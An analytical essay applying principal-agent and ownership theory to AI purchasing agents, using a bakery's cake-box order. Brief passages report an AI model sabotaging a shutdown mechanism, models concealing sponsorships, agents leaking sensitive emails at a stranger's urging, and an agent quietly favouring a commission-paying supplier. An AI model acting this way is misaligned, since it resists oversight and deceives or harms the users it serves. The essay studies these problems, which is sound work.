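# Who holds the power when people delegate to better-informed AI agents: agency slack, monitoring costs and control rights

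## Delegation, hidden knowledge and agency slack

The principal–agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone else to do a job the way one wants it done. One person or body, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, who knows things about the task that the principal does not and may have other aims. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) opens its analysis of owners and managers with Adam Smith's remark that company directors, who manage other people's money, will not watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. The economist Stephen Ross and the institutional theorist Barry Mitnick developed principal–agent theory largely independently in the early 1970s, according to *Agency Theory* (Zhang and Papagiannidis, 2025). Scholars have since applied it to insurance, sales forces, parliaments and the United Nations.

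People usually delegate because the agent knows more, which also makes the agent hard to supervise. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, quote the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued that a principal picks an agent for specialised knowledge and so can never hope to check the agent's performance completely. A principal who could check everything would need the agent only to save time.

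Several writers now apply the theory to AI agents, programs that take a goal from a person and plan and carry out the steps with little supervision. The person is the principal and the program is the agent.

### An AI agent places an order

Suppose a bakery owner needs 5,000 cake boxes before December. She tells an AI agent to choose a supplier and place the order for no more than $3,000. The agent reads catalogues, asks for quotes, compares delivery terms and buys the boxes. An hour later, the owner has a confirmation and a paragraph explaining the agent's choice.

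This fits Jensen and Meckling's definition of an agency relationship, in which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives it some authority to make decisions. If the owner had specified the supplier and the box herself, she would have delegated the task with almost no authority.

The agent now knows things relevant to the task that the owner does not, which economists call information asymmetry. Some of what she lacks is hidden information, meaning facts about the world, such as which supplier delivered late last winter, or about the agent itself, such as how reliably it reads a contract. The rest is hidden action, also called moral hazard, which is conduct she cannot observe. For example, she does not see whether the agent compared thirty firms or two. Laffont and Martimort add non-verifiability, where both sides know the facts but no court can establish them. The owner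 and the company that runs the agent may agree that the boxes are flimsy, but she may be unable to prove that the order broke her instruction to buy "sturdy" ones.

The owner may not be the only party her agent serves. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, point out that users seldom program the agents that act for them, and that an agent may quietly favour its provider or an advertiser, which they call "shadow principals". Political science offers a stricter definition. In *Delegation under anarchy*, a 2006 chapter on why states hand tasks to international organisations, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues reserve the word principal for an actor who both grants authority and can take it back. An advertiser is not a principal by this definition, because it did not give the agent the job of buying boxes and cannot withdraw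 it. The provider is harder to classify because it can switch the service off, but the boxes are not being bought on its behalf. The owner is therefore the principal for this task, and the others are third parties with influence over her agent.

### Discretion, slack, loss and rent

Suppose three firms can supply the boxes within the ceiling. After paying the bill, the owner would be $400 better off with Ashworth, the firm she has always used and would have picked herself. She would be $1,000 better off with Bell, which she has never heard of, and $700 better off with Crane, which pays a $100 commission to the company that runs the AI agent.

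Discretion is the range of choices that the agent can make without anyone stopping it. Here it includes all three firms. Hawkins and colleagues call this range "autonomy" and reserve "discretion" for the leeway that a principal deliberately writes into the contract by stating a goal and leaving the steps open. In their example, United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose which sites to inspect and how to gather evidence, but constant pressure from the United States and other members of the Security Council left them little room to act independently. An AI agent's real range of choice can also be wider than its instructions allow. If the owner writes "certified suppliers only" but cannot tell a genuine certificate from a lapsed one, the agent can choose suppliers whose certificates have lapsed.

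Agency slack is the agent's use of that range in ways the principal would not want. Hawkins and colleagues divide it into two forms. Shirking is doing too little on the principal's behalf, as when the agent asks two firms for quotes and stops before reaching Bell. Slippage is shifting the result from what the principal prefers towards what the agent prefers, as when the agent finds Bell but orders from Crane because of the commission.

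Both terms have to be adapted for AI agents. A human buyer who shirks has less work to do, but when an AI agent cuts its search short, the saving goes to whoever pays for the computing. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that AI agents have no inherent values, only objectives that people have programmed, and that these differ from the principal's because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. Slippage in an AI agent therefore comes from how people designed it, whether through an oversight in training or through the commercial interests that Stocker and Lehr describe, though the owner still ends up with the same order from Crane.

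Slack is hard to observe even in large public bodies. In *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022) studied sixteen United Nations institutions and had to infer slack from whether member states hired someone to evaluate the institution, set up a committee to monitor it, cut its budget or reduced its staff. They found two combinations of conditions that went with slack. Both included staffing rules that favoured the institution; one added wide access for third parties, and the other added extensive delegated authority and a vague mandate. The researchers acknowledge that states also cut budgets for other reasons and that some slack goes unpunished. They also note that one of their examples, the American complaint that the appeals body of the World Trade Organization had overstepped its mandate, might instead reflect a change in Washington's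 own preferences. Undetected slack is the more serious problem for the bakery. An owner who never learns about Bell has no reason to punish anyone, so a measure based on her reactions would show no slack.

Agency loss is how far the result falls short of what a fully informed principal would have chosen. If the agent orders from Crane, the loss is $300, the distance from Bell. Much depends on the benchmark. Compared with Ashworth, the owner's own choice, Crane leaves her $300 better off, so an agent can cause a loss and still be well worth using. Sieberer, in *The Institutional Power of Western European Parliaments*, a 2011 study of fifteen legislatures, makes the corresponding point about parliaments and cabinets: a parliament that decides everything itself makes agency loss logically impossible and gives up whatever delegation would have brought. (Hawkins and colleagues use "agency losses"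 more broadly, so that the term includes what the principal spends on supervision. On their usage even a perfectly sincere agent causes some loss.)

Agency rent is what the agent gains beyond the least that would make it take the task. If the agent is a program with no bank account, the gain goes to the company that provides it. Crane's $100 commission is a rent if the company would have run the task for its ordinary fee alone. Rent and slack often occur together, though either can occur alone. Suppose the agent orders from Bell, as the owner would wish, and the company charges her $150 for a service it would have provided for $50. The choice of supplier contains no slack, but the company collects a $100 rent. Conversely, an agent that stops searching too early may cost the owner hundreds of dollars while saving its provider a few cents.

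### What delegation costs

Jensen and Meckling observe that neither the principal nor the agent can ensure, at zero cost, that the agent will make the best decisions for the principal. They define agency costs as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on bonding, and a residual loss.

Monitoring includes the hour the owner spends reading the agent's log and telephoning a firm the agent rejected. Jensen and Meckling use the word broadly, for efforts to control the agent as well as observe it, so budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes all count. The $3,000 ceiling is monitoring in their sense, although the owner learns nothing from it about what the agent did.

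Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee that it will not harm the principal, or to compensate her if it does. The company behind the AI agent might pay an outside auditor to confirm that commissions do not affect its rankings, or promise a refund if a supplier fails to deliver. The company has to provide such guarantees because the program owns nothing it could forfeit.

The residual loss is the money value of the divergence remaining after both sides have spent as much on monitoring and bonding as is worthwhile. If the owner's hour is worth $40, the refund promise costs the company $20, and the agent still orders from Crane, the residual loss is $300 and the agency costs total $360. For another $350, the owner could hire a purchasing consultant who would certainly find Bell. That would remove the residual loss but raise the total to $410, so she does better to accept the inferior order.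 Jensen and Meckling likewise conclude that a manager's failure to maximise the value of the firm can be perfectly consistent with efficiency, because perfect obedience would cost more than it saved.

The usual alternative to monitoring an agent is paying by results. Zhang and Papagiannidis explain that contracts based on conduct suit tasks where the principal can see the conduct fairly well and the results are noisy or slow to appear, while contracts based on outcomes suit tasks whose results she can measure at reasonable cost, provided that the agent can bear the risk. The bakery order fits neither case well. The owner sees little of the search, and she learns how good the boxes are only over months, as they are exposed to damp storerooms and careless drivers. A bonus for good results would go to the company, which might or might not use it to improve the agent.

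### Why slack needs both a conflict and a secret

The standard economic argument is that slack requires both a conflict of interest and information that the agent has and the owner lacks. Laffont and Martimort first consider an agent with different aims but no private information. If the owner could see every quote, every step of the search and the commission from Crane, she could offer terms under which only an order from Bell earned a fee. The conflict of interest would remain but would not harm her. Their argument assumes that she can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer and that a court will enforce it, which are strong assumptions for a $3,000 order. But more information would reduce slack even if enforcement were imperfect. Sieberer reasons similarly that when a parliament learns more about what its cabinet is doing, ministers move towards parliament's wishes even where they disagree with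 them.

In the reverse case, the agent has private knowledge but shares the owner's aims. Economists studied this case first, in team theory, which Marschak and Radner developed into its mature form in 1972. Team members know different things but want the same outcome, so their only problem is getting the right information to the right person. If the agent ranked suppliers exactly as the owner would with the same knowledge, it could order from Bell without explaining why. Sieberer describes the political equivalent, in which a parliament that manages to select like-minded ministers gets what it wants when they follow their own preferences.

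LaCroix disagrees with part of this. He holds that unequal information alone can lead an agent to act inadvertently against the principal's wishes, even when their incentives are identical, and that with AI systems a badly specified objective can be enough to cause trouble. The disagreement is largely about what counts as the problem. An agent with the right aims may misread Bell's delivery dates, order from Crane in good faith and cost the owner $300. The owner has every reason to mind this agency loss, but it is neither shirking nor slippage, because the agent did not hold back effort or pursue another aim, and better aims would not have prevented it.

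A badly specified objective is a harder case for the economists. Suppose the owner asks for the cheapest boxes when she wants the cheapest ones that will hold a cake. A program that follows her words literally has a different objective from hers, even though she gave it that objective. If she can see what it is about to buy and judge the quality of the boxes, she will correct the instruction before it pays. Otherwise, the flimsy boxes arrive. The mistake therefore does harm when she fails to see its effects in time, so Laffont and Martimort's two conditions still largely hold.

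### Whose capacity is it?

Jensen and Meckling argue that because monitoring and bonding are never free, a manager ends up controlling some resources that he can use, within limits, to satisfy his own preferences. He cannot control his subordinates perfectly either, so they take some of those resources for their own ends. The same could happen when an AI agent passes parts of a job to other AI agents.

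Whether such control counts as power depends on how power is defined. Sieberer, writing about parliaments, treats it as a potential for action, whether or not its holder uses it. By that definition, slack is a poor measure of power. An agent that always orders from Bell has caused no slack and no loss, yet it could have ordered from Crane any time without the owner finding out. The owner could also have dismissed the agent at any time, and she has been getting better boxes than she could have found herself.

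When an agent can do more than its principal can check, there are three answers to the question of whose power the extra capacity is. One assigns it to whoever has the right to decide, including the right to settle whatever the instructions left open. Another assigns it to whoever has the information and so effectively determines which supplier gets the order. The third counts it as the principal's power to the extent that she benefits from it.

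## The view that power lies with whoever has the right to decide

The bakery owner's agent knows far more about cardboard suppliers than she does, but she can cap its budget, cancel its order and replace it with another agent. It can do none of these things to her. Anyone who locates power in the right to decide would therefore say that she holds it, since the agent makes choices with her permission and she can withdraw that permission.

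The most careful defence of this view came from economists trying to explain why a company would buy its supplier when it could sign a contract with it instead. They argued that no contract covers everything, and that the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

### What a contract leaves open

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish specific rights, which the parties list in their contract, from residual rights, which cover everything else. The list is never complete, because the parties would have to foresee every situation, decide what each of them should do in it, and describe all this clearly enough for a court to enforce. A contract for cake boxes, for example, would need clauses for a damp warehouse, a dock strike, a merger between two suppliers and a shift in demand towards taller cakes. Long before the list is complete, drafting another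 clause costs more than the clause is worth, so the parties sign an incomplete contract.

When a contract doesn't cover something, such as the arrival of the taller cakes, someone still has to decide what to do. In Grossman and Hart's own example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. New information then makes a second run profitable, but the contract doesn't provide for one, so whoever owns the printing press decides. This is the residual control right, the right to control every aspect of an asset that its owner has not given away by contract. Grossman and Hart virtually define ownership as holding this right.

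The right is valuable because the other party has to bargain with its holder. Suppose the second run would earn $12,000 after printing costs. If the printer owns the press, neither party earns anything unless they agree, so an even split gives each of them $6,000. If the publisher owns the press and could hire a substitute printer for an extra $2,000, the publisher can count on $10,000 whatever the original printer does. Only the remaining $2,000 depends on their agreement, and if they split it evenly, the publisher gets $11,000 in total and the printer gets $1,000. Both parties know the run is profitable, so it goes ahead in either case, but ownership changes how they divide the money.

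It also changes how people behave beforehand. A printer who expects $1,000 instead of $6,000 has less reason to learn how this publisher likes its books made. Grossman and Hart conclude that concentrating control has costs as well as benefits, and that an owner cannot remove the costs by promising to interfere only when it would help. Such a promise would have to list the occasions for interfering, but residual rights are by definition those nobody can list in advance.

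Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat ownership as a single power, the right to exclude other people from using an asset. In their example, a chef on a luxury yacht can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that a tycoon, the only possible customer, would value at 240. The skill is useless off the yacht, and substitute skippers are easy to find. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon, expects a third of the 240, or 80, and does not learn. If the tycoon owns it, the chef needs only the tycoon's agreement, expects half, or 120, and does learn. The chef would also learn if he owned the yacht himself. But if the skipper also has a costly skill to learn, both will learn only if the tycoon owns the yacht.

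Even if the tycoon can't cook, he gets the meals he wants because the chef needs the tycoon's galley. This kind of dependence is the best reason for thinking that a person can hold power over someone who knows more. Hart and Moore argue that workers act partly in the interest of whoever will decide whether they keep access to the assets they work with. AI agents also need assets, such as computing power, passwords and a way to pay, and whoever can withhold these is in something like the tycoon's position.

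Hart and Moore also distinguish control from profit. A company can buy a share of another company's profits by contract, and needs to own that company only if it wants to make the decisions. On their account, receiving the whole benefit of an order from Bell would not give a bakery owner control over the decision to order from Bell.

The parties to all of this bargaining know the same things. The publisher knows that a second run would pay, and the tycoon knows what dinner is worth to him. The bakery owner, by contrast, has never heard of Bell, so she cannot hold out for Bell's boxes. Owning the agent would not inform her either. Grossman and Hart assume that ownership itself reveals nothing new, since an employer can audit a separate company in any way that it could audit a subsidiary. Their theory shows that the right to decide is very valuable to someone who knows what to ask for, but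 leaves open how valuable it is to someone who merely approves whatever the agent proposes.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) applies the idea to AI. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores, the designer writes a reward function that assigns a value to each action in each situation. Like the publisher, the designer cannot anticipate every situation, so the reward function has gaps, as a contract does. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) concludes from this that nobody can be sure what AI agents optimise.

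Suppose a designer rewards the bakery's agent for low prices and prompt delivery, and the agent finds a supplier who will take 5% off in exchange for the bakery's customer list. The reward function does not cover customer lists. A human buyer's contract might not cover them either, but the buyer would know not to hand them over. This difference is central to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument that human contracts work as well as they do because law and culture fill gaps in the written terms with implied ones. They therefore propose work on AI that could reproduce the mental processes people use to connect a contract to those outside rules.

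The likeness also fails when a gap appears. When the publisher and the printer notice that their contract does not cover a second run, they stop and negotiate, and the owner of the press has the better position. An AI agent can act without stopping, because training has already shaped what it will do about the customer list, even though nobody chose that behaviour. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a language model to write security flaws into code. When a user described trouble with a spouse, the model recommended hiring an assassin. Nobody had bargained over that answer or used a right to choose it. The designer keeps the right to fill the gaps in a reward function, but must either find each gap before the agent reaches it or make the agent pause and ask.

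The yacht example also needs adapting for AI agents. The chef learns the cuisine because he wants his share of the 240, whereas an AI agent has no earnings to protect, so the threat of exclusion works mainly on the company that provides it. But a designer can try to change the agent's aims directly, which a tycoon cannot do to a chef. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that designers might eliminate shirking this way and make monitoring unnecessary, but they add that opaque systems may be harder for people to control. The right to exclude an agent gives its holder little power unless they can exclude it in practice, and Hadfield and Koh also mention experiments in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a mechanism for switching it off.

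### Knowledge that can move

The tycoon who controls the galley still lacks the chef's skill, but AI may allow an owner to acquire that skill as well. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) applies the theory of ownership to this possibility. It starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could collect what local people know about their own circumstances, so decisions should stay with them.

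Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, say of cafés in the same chain. Each party puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They later divide the earnings by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. Three parties can join in six orders. A given manager is last in two of them, second after headquarters in one, and ahead of headquarters in the other three. In those three he has to produce alone, because the managers cannot work together without headquarters.

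Two quantities decide who should own the cafés:

- λ, the coordination multiplier, is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. It is at least 1.
- α, local autonomy, is the fraction of the value of that effort, as it would be with headquarters and his own café, that the manager can obtain without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1. (The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole use the same letter for something unrelated, the congruence between an agent's preferred choice and the principal's interest.)

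Let *v* be the value of a little extra effort when a manager works with headquarters and his own café only, and let *T* be its value when all three parties work together. The manager's return on that effort is then

- *T*/3 + λ*v*/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, and
- *T*/3 + *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if each manager owns his own.

The last term appears only under local ownership, because a manager without a café earns nothing alone. Central ownership gives the manager more reason to work when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to **λ > 1 + 3α**. For example, if a manager could obtain a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to raise the value of his effort by more than 60%. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total whenever the inequality holds. It can also produce more when the inequality doesn't hold,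 if headquarters' investment matters enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add the kind of knowledge Hayek had in mind. They assume that a café is worthless without what its manager knows, and that the manager cannot hand that knowledge over. When headquarters has only one manager's cooperation, owning the other café adds nothing, so the multiplier λ drops out of the comparison. Local ownership still gives each manager something to fall back on if talks fail, and it does not weaken headquarters' incentives. So the managers should own the cafés, however valuable coordination is.

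AI reverses this result if it turns the manager's knowledge into records that someone else can copy. Headquarters can then own both the café and the knowledge, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. AI also lets headquarters follow more cafés. If headquarters can follow only *K* of *N* identical cafés, the threshold becomes λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)). With ten cafés and α at 0.2, the threshold falls from about 2.5 when headquarters can follow five cafés to about 1.24 when it can follow all ten.

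One of their earliest cases is Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s used a central computer system to dictate when each shop mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples. Debbi Fields, the co-founder, said managers were there to carry out the plan, not make one. Much of the evidence they cite concerns older information technology like this, especially in retail, so it supports the mechanism better than it supports the forecast.

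Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, accepts that AI could centralise control in this way but argues that it could equally decentralise it. In a franchise, the knowledge that is hard to write down is often held at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the shops' routines are already in the franchise manual. A restaurant owner with powerful AI could forecast demand and manage stock without a franchiser. One person could do the work of a department, and if several competing firms sell the technology, nobody will be able to keep these abilities to themselves. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig grant that knowledge could move outwards from the centre, but they expect coordination to favour central control wherever λ is high and α is low. The disagreement is largely about where the scarce knowledge is now and who will have access to AI.

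Goldfarb's examples of independence include the small sellers on Amazon's marketplace and on Shopify. These sellers make their own business decisions, but Amazon can remove a seller from its marketplace, which is the right that Hart and Moore identify with ownership. A bakery that relies on someone else's AI agent likewise gains an ability, but the agent's owner can withdraw it. The bakery's owner may also become easier to replace. A chain that bought the bakery would still need her as long as her knowledge of her customers stayed in her head, but after two years of handling her orders, an AI agent may hold much of that knowledge in a form that others can copy.

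The model identifies the arrangement that would produce the most, assuming the parties choose it together. It does not predict who would win a struggle for control. It also does not assign every right to people at the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that contracts remain incomplete even between machines, so AI agents far from headquarters may need residual rights of their own. A rover at the edge of a crater on Mars cannot wait for instructions, because a signal takes several minutes to travel each way. Its controllers can still withdraw permission, but this affects only its later actions.

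### Obedience without supervision

A right may govern what the agent does even if its holder never uses it. Take Crane's $100 commission, and suppose the company behind the agent expects to earn another $1,500 from the owner if she stays. If there is a 10% chance that she will discover the commission and leave, taking it costs the company $150 on average, so the company does better to have the agent order from Bell. An observer would see no audit, complaint or dismissal. If the chance were 5%, the expected cost would be $75, and the company would take the commission.

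In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran made this argument about the United States Congress. Critics believed that regulators had escaped Congress's control, because it seldom held hearings about them and its members often knew little about their work. Weingast and Moran replied that hearings are a burdensome punishment, which Congress saves for agencies that stop doing what it wants. The better the threat of a hearing works, the fewer hearings Congress has to hold, so rare hearings are consistent with control as well as with neglect.

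They looked for other evidence at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. They used ratings from the campaign group Americans for Democratic Action to measure senators' support for consumer activism. Between 1964 and 1976, when the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC was more activist, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law protecting small businesses.

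The FTC's clash with Congress in 1979 came after an almost complete change in the subcommittee's membership. Only two of the subcommittee's six members in 1977 had served on it the year before. Over the next two years, the subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. On this reading, the FTC had been obedient all along, and the clash arose because the members it had obeyed had left.

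Congress can also leave much of the monitoring to others. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, contrast police patrols, in which legislators inspect agencies on their own initiative, with fire alarms, which are procedures that let people complain when an agency has strayed. Fire alarms take legislators less effort. Hall and Miler (2008) add that legislators must occasionally step in for such arrangements to work, and Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, argues that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on agencies. Fire alarms also depend on someone knowing that there is something to complain about. A company knows at once when the FTC prosecutes it, but Bell will never learn that the bakery's agent passed it over, so it can't complain.

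The political scientist Terry Moe attacked this theory of congressional control in 1987. According to adambrown.info's *Moe*, a set of reading notes on his article, he objected that the theory's supporters assume Congress is in control and then illustrate how it might be, which shows that control is possible but not that anyone should expect it. He also challenged the FTC studies and complained that the theory concentrates on Congress when other institutions influence agencies too.

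Moe's objection is hard to answer because Congress may leave an agency alone for very different reasons. The agency may fear punishment, share the committee's aims, or be misbehaving without anyone noticing, or legislators may have noticed but have other priorities. Weingast and Moran's caseload figures are evidence against simple neglect, since an agency that ignored its overseers would have no reason to change its cases when they changed. But the figures do not show whether the agency feared its overseers or agreed with them. The FTC chairman whom Congress attacked in 1979 had once been chief of staff of the Senate committee responsible for the commission, and a shift in public mood could have changed the views of voters, senators and commissioners at the same time. In *Learning from Oversight* (1994), Lupia and McCubbins still found scholars divided between those who equated delegation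 with abdication and those who thought oversight sufficient.

The bakery owner could test her agent in a similar way by changing her mind. If she asks for recycled cardboard and recycled boxes arrive, she knows that the agent is not ignoring her. She still knows nothing about the commission, because an agent can follow every instruction she can check and do as it likes elsewhere. Her right to leave deterred the company only because the company put the chance of discovery at 10%. Control by anticipation depends on what the other side believes she can find out, so an owner with a reputation for suspicion may get better service than she would if the other side knew how little she could discover.

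With an AI agent, it is also unclear who anticipates the risk of discovery. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that AI agents have no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so liability cannot deter them as it deters a human agent. The company can take the risk into account when it designs the agent, but others may also have a say in the design.

### Developer, deployer and user

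Suppose one firm, the developer, trained the language model behind the bakery's agent. A second firm, the deployer, built the purchasing service, wrote its standing instructions and decided what the agent may do without asking. The bakery's owner types a request. Cheong and colleagues observe that American agency law assumes two parties, a principal who keeps a right of control and an agent who owes the principal loyalty. Control over an AI agent is spread across the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the standing instructions, the tools and the safety filters, and the user cannot see or change any of them. They conclude that it is indeterminate who counts as the principal.

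Hart and Moore's test of who can exclude whom gives a more definite answer. The developer can withdraw the model from the deployer. The deployer can replace the model with a competitor's, forbid purchases above some amount or close the owner's account. The owner can withhold her money and cancel the service, but she cannot replace the model while keeping the service. Hart and Moore compare this to a customer who can stop dealing with an outside firm but cannot dismiss one of its workers, and they expect those workers to tend to side with their own employer.

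Some evidence fits that expectation. Cheong and colleagues report a test by Wu and colleagues (2026) of 23 language models making commercial recommendations. Most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship from users. They also promoted payday loans when the standing instructions called for it.

The owner's rights over her agent are therefore closer to Grossman and Hart's specific rights than to their residual ones. She may specify the product, the deadline and the most she will pay, but her request is an incomplete contract. How the agent handles whatever she leaves open, such as whether a commission should count in a supplier's favour, depends largely on the deployer's standing instructions and, where those don't cover it, on the developer's training. She keeps the residual rights over her money and her shop, so she can still refuse to reorder.

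Someone with no rights at all may sometimes decide what an AI agent does. Cheong and colleagues also cite Shapira and colleagues (2026), who recorded AI agents disclosing 124 emails with sensitive personal details after someone other than their owner described the request as urgent. This is a difficulty for the view that power lies with whoever holds the rights, because the owner's right to instruct the agents was never in doubt. LaCroix focuses instead on people who are affected by an AI system but not consulted. LaCroix argues that asking whether a system is aligned is incomplete until someone specifies for whom, and that the people most affected may have the least opportunity to correct it.

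Ownership could move towards the user. Hadfield and Koh note that some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A bakery owner who ran one could retrain it, replace it or switch it off without a developer's or a deployer's permission. But Grossman and Hart assumed that owning a firm does not by itself give the owner new information, and the same would be true of owning a model. She would have complete control over its billions of numbers but could not interpret them.

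The law could instead assign responsibility for an AI agent's actions. Hadfield and Koh discuss a rule requiring every AI agent that makes contracts to be registered to an identified person or company, who would be responsible for everything it did. They note that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent, and that ordinary agency law limits a principal's liability to acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. They also think it is unclear whether users will have the technical means to enforce limits on an agent given an instruction as general as "go make $1 million".

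## The view that power lies with whoever has the information

An official in a government ministry owns neither the building nor the files and must account for whatever he uses. Weber (1947), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, made this separation from ownership part of his definition of bureaucracy. Yet he wrote that, in the long run, the trained permanent official is more likely to get his way than the Cabinet minister above him, who is not a specialist. This conflicts with Hart and Moore's test, by which officials should have little power because the state can exclude them from everything they work with.

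Weber called bureaucratic administration "control on the basis of knowledge". Officials have two kinds of knowledge: their technical training, and the facts and documents they gather through their work, some of which they guard as official secrets. An AI purchasing agent could have both advantages over a bakery owner, since it can compare contracts faster and keeps the records of every order. Weber thought only business owners had stayed relatively free of this control, and an owner who hands her purchasing to an AI agent gives up some of that freedom.

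Weber's observation leaves open why a minister with the right to overrule an official would so often do as the official suggests.

### Aghion and Tirole's model

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a model to explain how power can lie with whoever has the information. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what is decided.

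In the model, a principal and an agent can carry out one project or none. There are at least three possible projects, and they look identical until someone investigates. Doing nothing is worth zero to both parties. Some projects are so bad that neither party would pick a project without investigating first. In the bakery's case, the projects are suppliers, and one of them might take the owner's deposit and go bankrupt.

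The principal's position depends on four quantities:

- *B* is her profit from the project she would choose if she knew everything. For the cake boxes it is $1,000, from Bell.
- *E* is the chance that she learns what every project is worth. Otherwise she learns nothing. A higher *E* costs her more time and effort.
- *e* is the same chance for the agent, who also pays for it in effort.
- α, the congruence, is the fraction of *B* that she gets on average when the agent's favourite project goes ahead. It is above 0 and at most 1. An agent that always chose Crane, worth $700 to her, would have an α of 0.7.

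The parties cannot describe the projects in advance, so their contract is incomplete and specifies only who will decide. If the principal decides, both parties first investigate, the agent tells her as much as he likes, and she then chooses.

With probability *E*, she knows what the projects are worth, picks her own favourite and gets *B*, whatever the agent recommends. With probability (1 − *E*)*e*, only the agent knows. He proposes his favourite, she approves it, and she gets α*B* on average. In the remaining cases neither of them knows anything and nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

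***EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*)**,

where *g*(*E*) is her cost of learning.

She approves the agent's proposal because rejecting it gives her nothing and choosing another project blindly could be disastrous. Even if the agent proves to her that Crane is worth $700, she still doesn't know which supplier is worth more. Aghion and Tirole call her approval rubber-stamping. The agent has real authority whenever he knows and she does not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

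### A human expert and an AI agent

Suppose the owner works first with a human purchasing expert and later with an AI agent that knows far more than she does about a much larger market. The figures below are invented and leave out the cost of learning.

| | Human expert | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the principal knows (*E*) | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the agent knows (*e*) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
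| Principal decides | 60% | 5% |
| Agent decides | 20% | 90% |
| Nothing happens | 20% | 5% |
| Principal's payoff if α = 0.9 | 0.78*B* | 0.86*B* |
| Principal's payoff if α = 0.3 | 0.66*B* | 0.32*B* |

The agent's share of the decisions rises from 20% to about 90% at either level of congruence. With *B* at $1,000, the owner gains about $80 from the change if α is 0.9 and loses about $340 if it is 0.3. She breaks even when α is about 0.78. The principal can therefore gain or lose when real authority passes to the agent.

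Her loss at the lower α comes from her own ignorance, not the agent's knowledge. If she still had a 60% chance of knowing the answer herself, an agent with an *e* of 0.95 would leave her with 0.71*B*, more than she got with the human expert.

An owner may know less because she has less reason to investigate or because she is less able to. In the model, she investigates until a little more effort is no longer worthwhile, and the return on that effort is (1 − α*e*)*B*. When α is 0.9, the better agent reduces this return from 0.55*B* to about 0.15*B*, so she has good reason to investigate less. When α is 0.3, the return falls only from 0.85*B* to about 0.72*B*. She then has almost as much reason to investigate as before, so if she has stopped, the subject has become too difficult or she has too little time.

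The model also implies a dollar value for the right to decide. As Aghion and Tirole note, this right matters only when both parties know what the projects are worth, because otherwise the uninformed party goes along with the informed one. If neither party changes how hard they investigate, the right is worth *Ee*(1 − α)*B* to the principal. With α at 0.3, that comes to $210 when she works with the human expert and about $33 when she works with the AI agent, though her contract could be worded identically in both cases. This is a good argument for locating power in information, since the principal keeps all her residual control rights but loses most of their value.

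### Overload, urgency and several superiors

The paper discusses several conditions that shift real authority to a subordinate while the principal keeps the right to decide. One is overload. The principal's cost of learning depends on the total effort she spends on all her subordinates, so each new one leaves less effort for the others. An owner who could reach an *E* of 0.6 with one agent would reach only 0.05 with each of twelve if she spread the same effort evenly. Without becoming any less capable, she would then be in the position shown in the table's second column.

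Overload applies to AI agents, because starting another one is much easier than hiring another buyer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says we need to find out how many AI agents a human expert can oversee reliably without excessive fatigue. Gans (2017) suggested in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that human judgment may also get worse as it has to cover a wider range of situations. Worse judgment would be more dangerous than the ignorance in Aghion and Tirole's model, where the principal knows when she has learned nothing. A tired principal may overrule a good proposal because she mistakenly thinks she understands it.

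Urgency has a different effect. The shorter the project, the less the owner gains from finding the best supplier. Suppose she can start investigating only once the agent has made a proposal, and each day of delay costs her a day's profit. Her chance of finding the best supplier starts at 10% a day and falls as the easy enquiries run out. Ignoring interest, the model implies that she should approve the proposal at once if the arrangement will last fewer than 10α/(1 − α) days, which is 90 days when α is 0.9 and about four days when it is 0.3.

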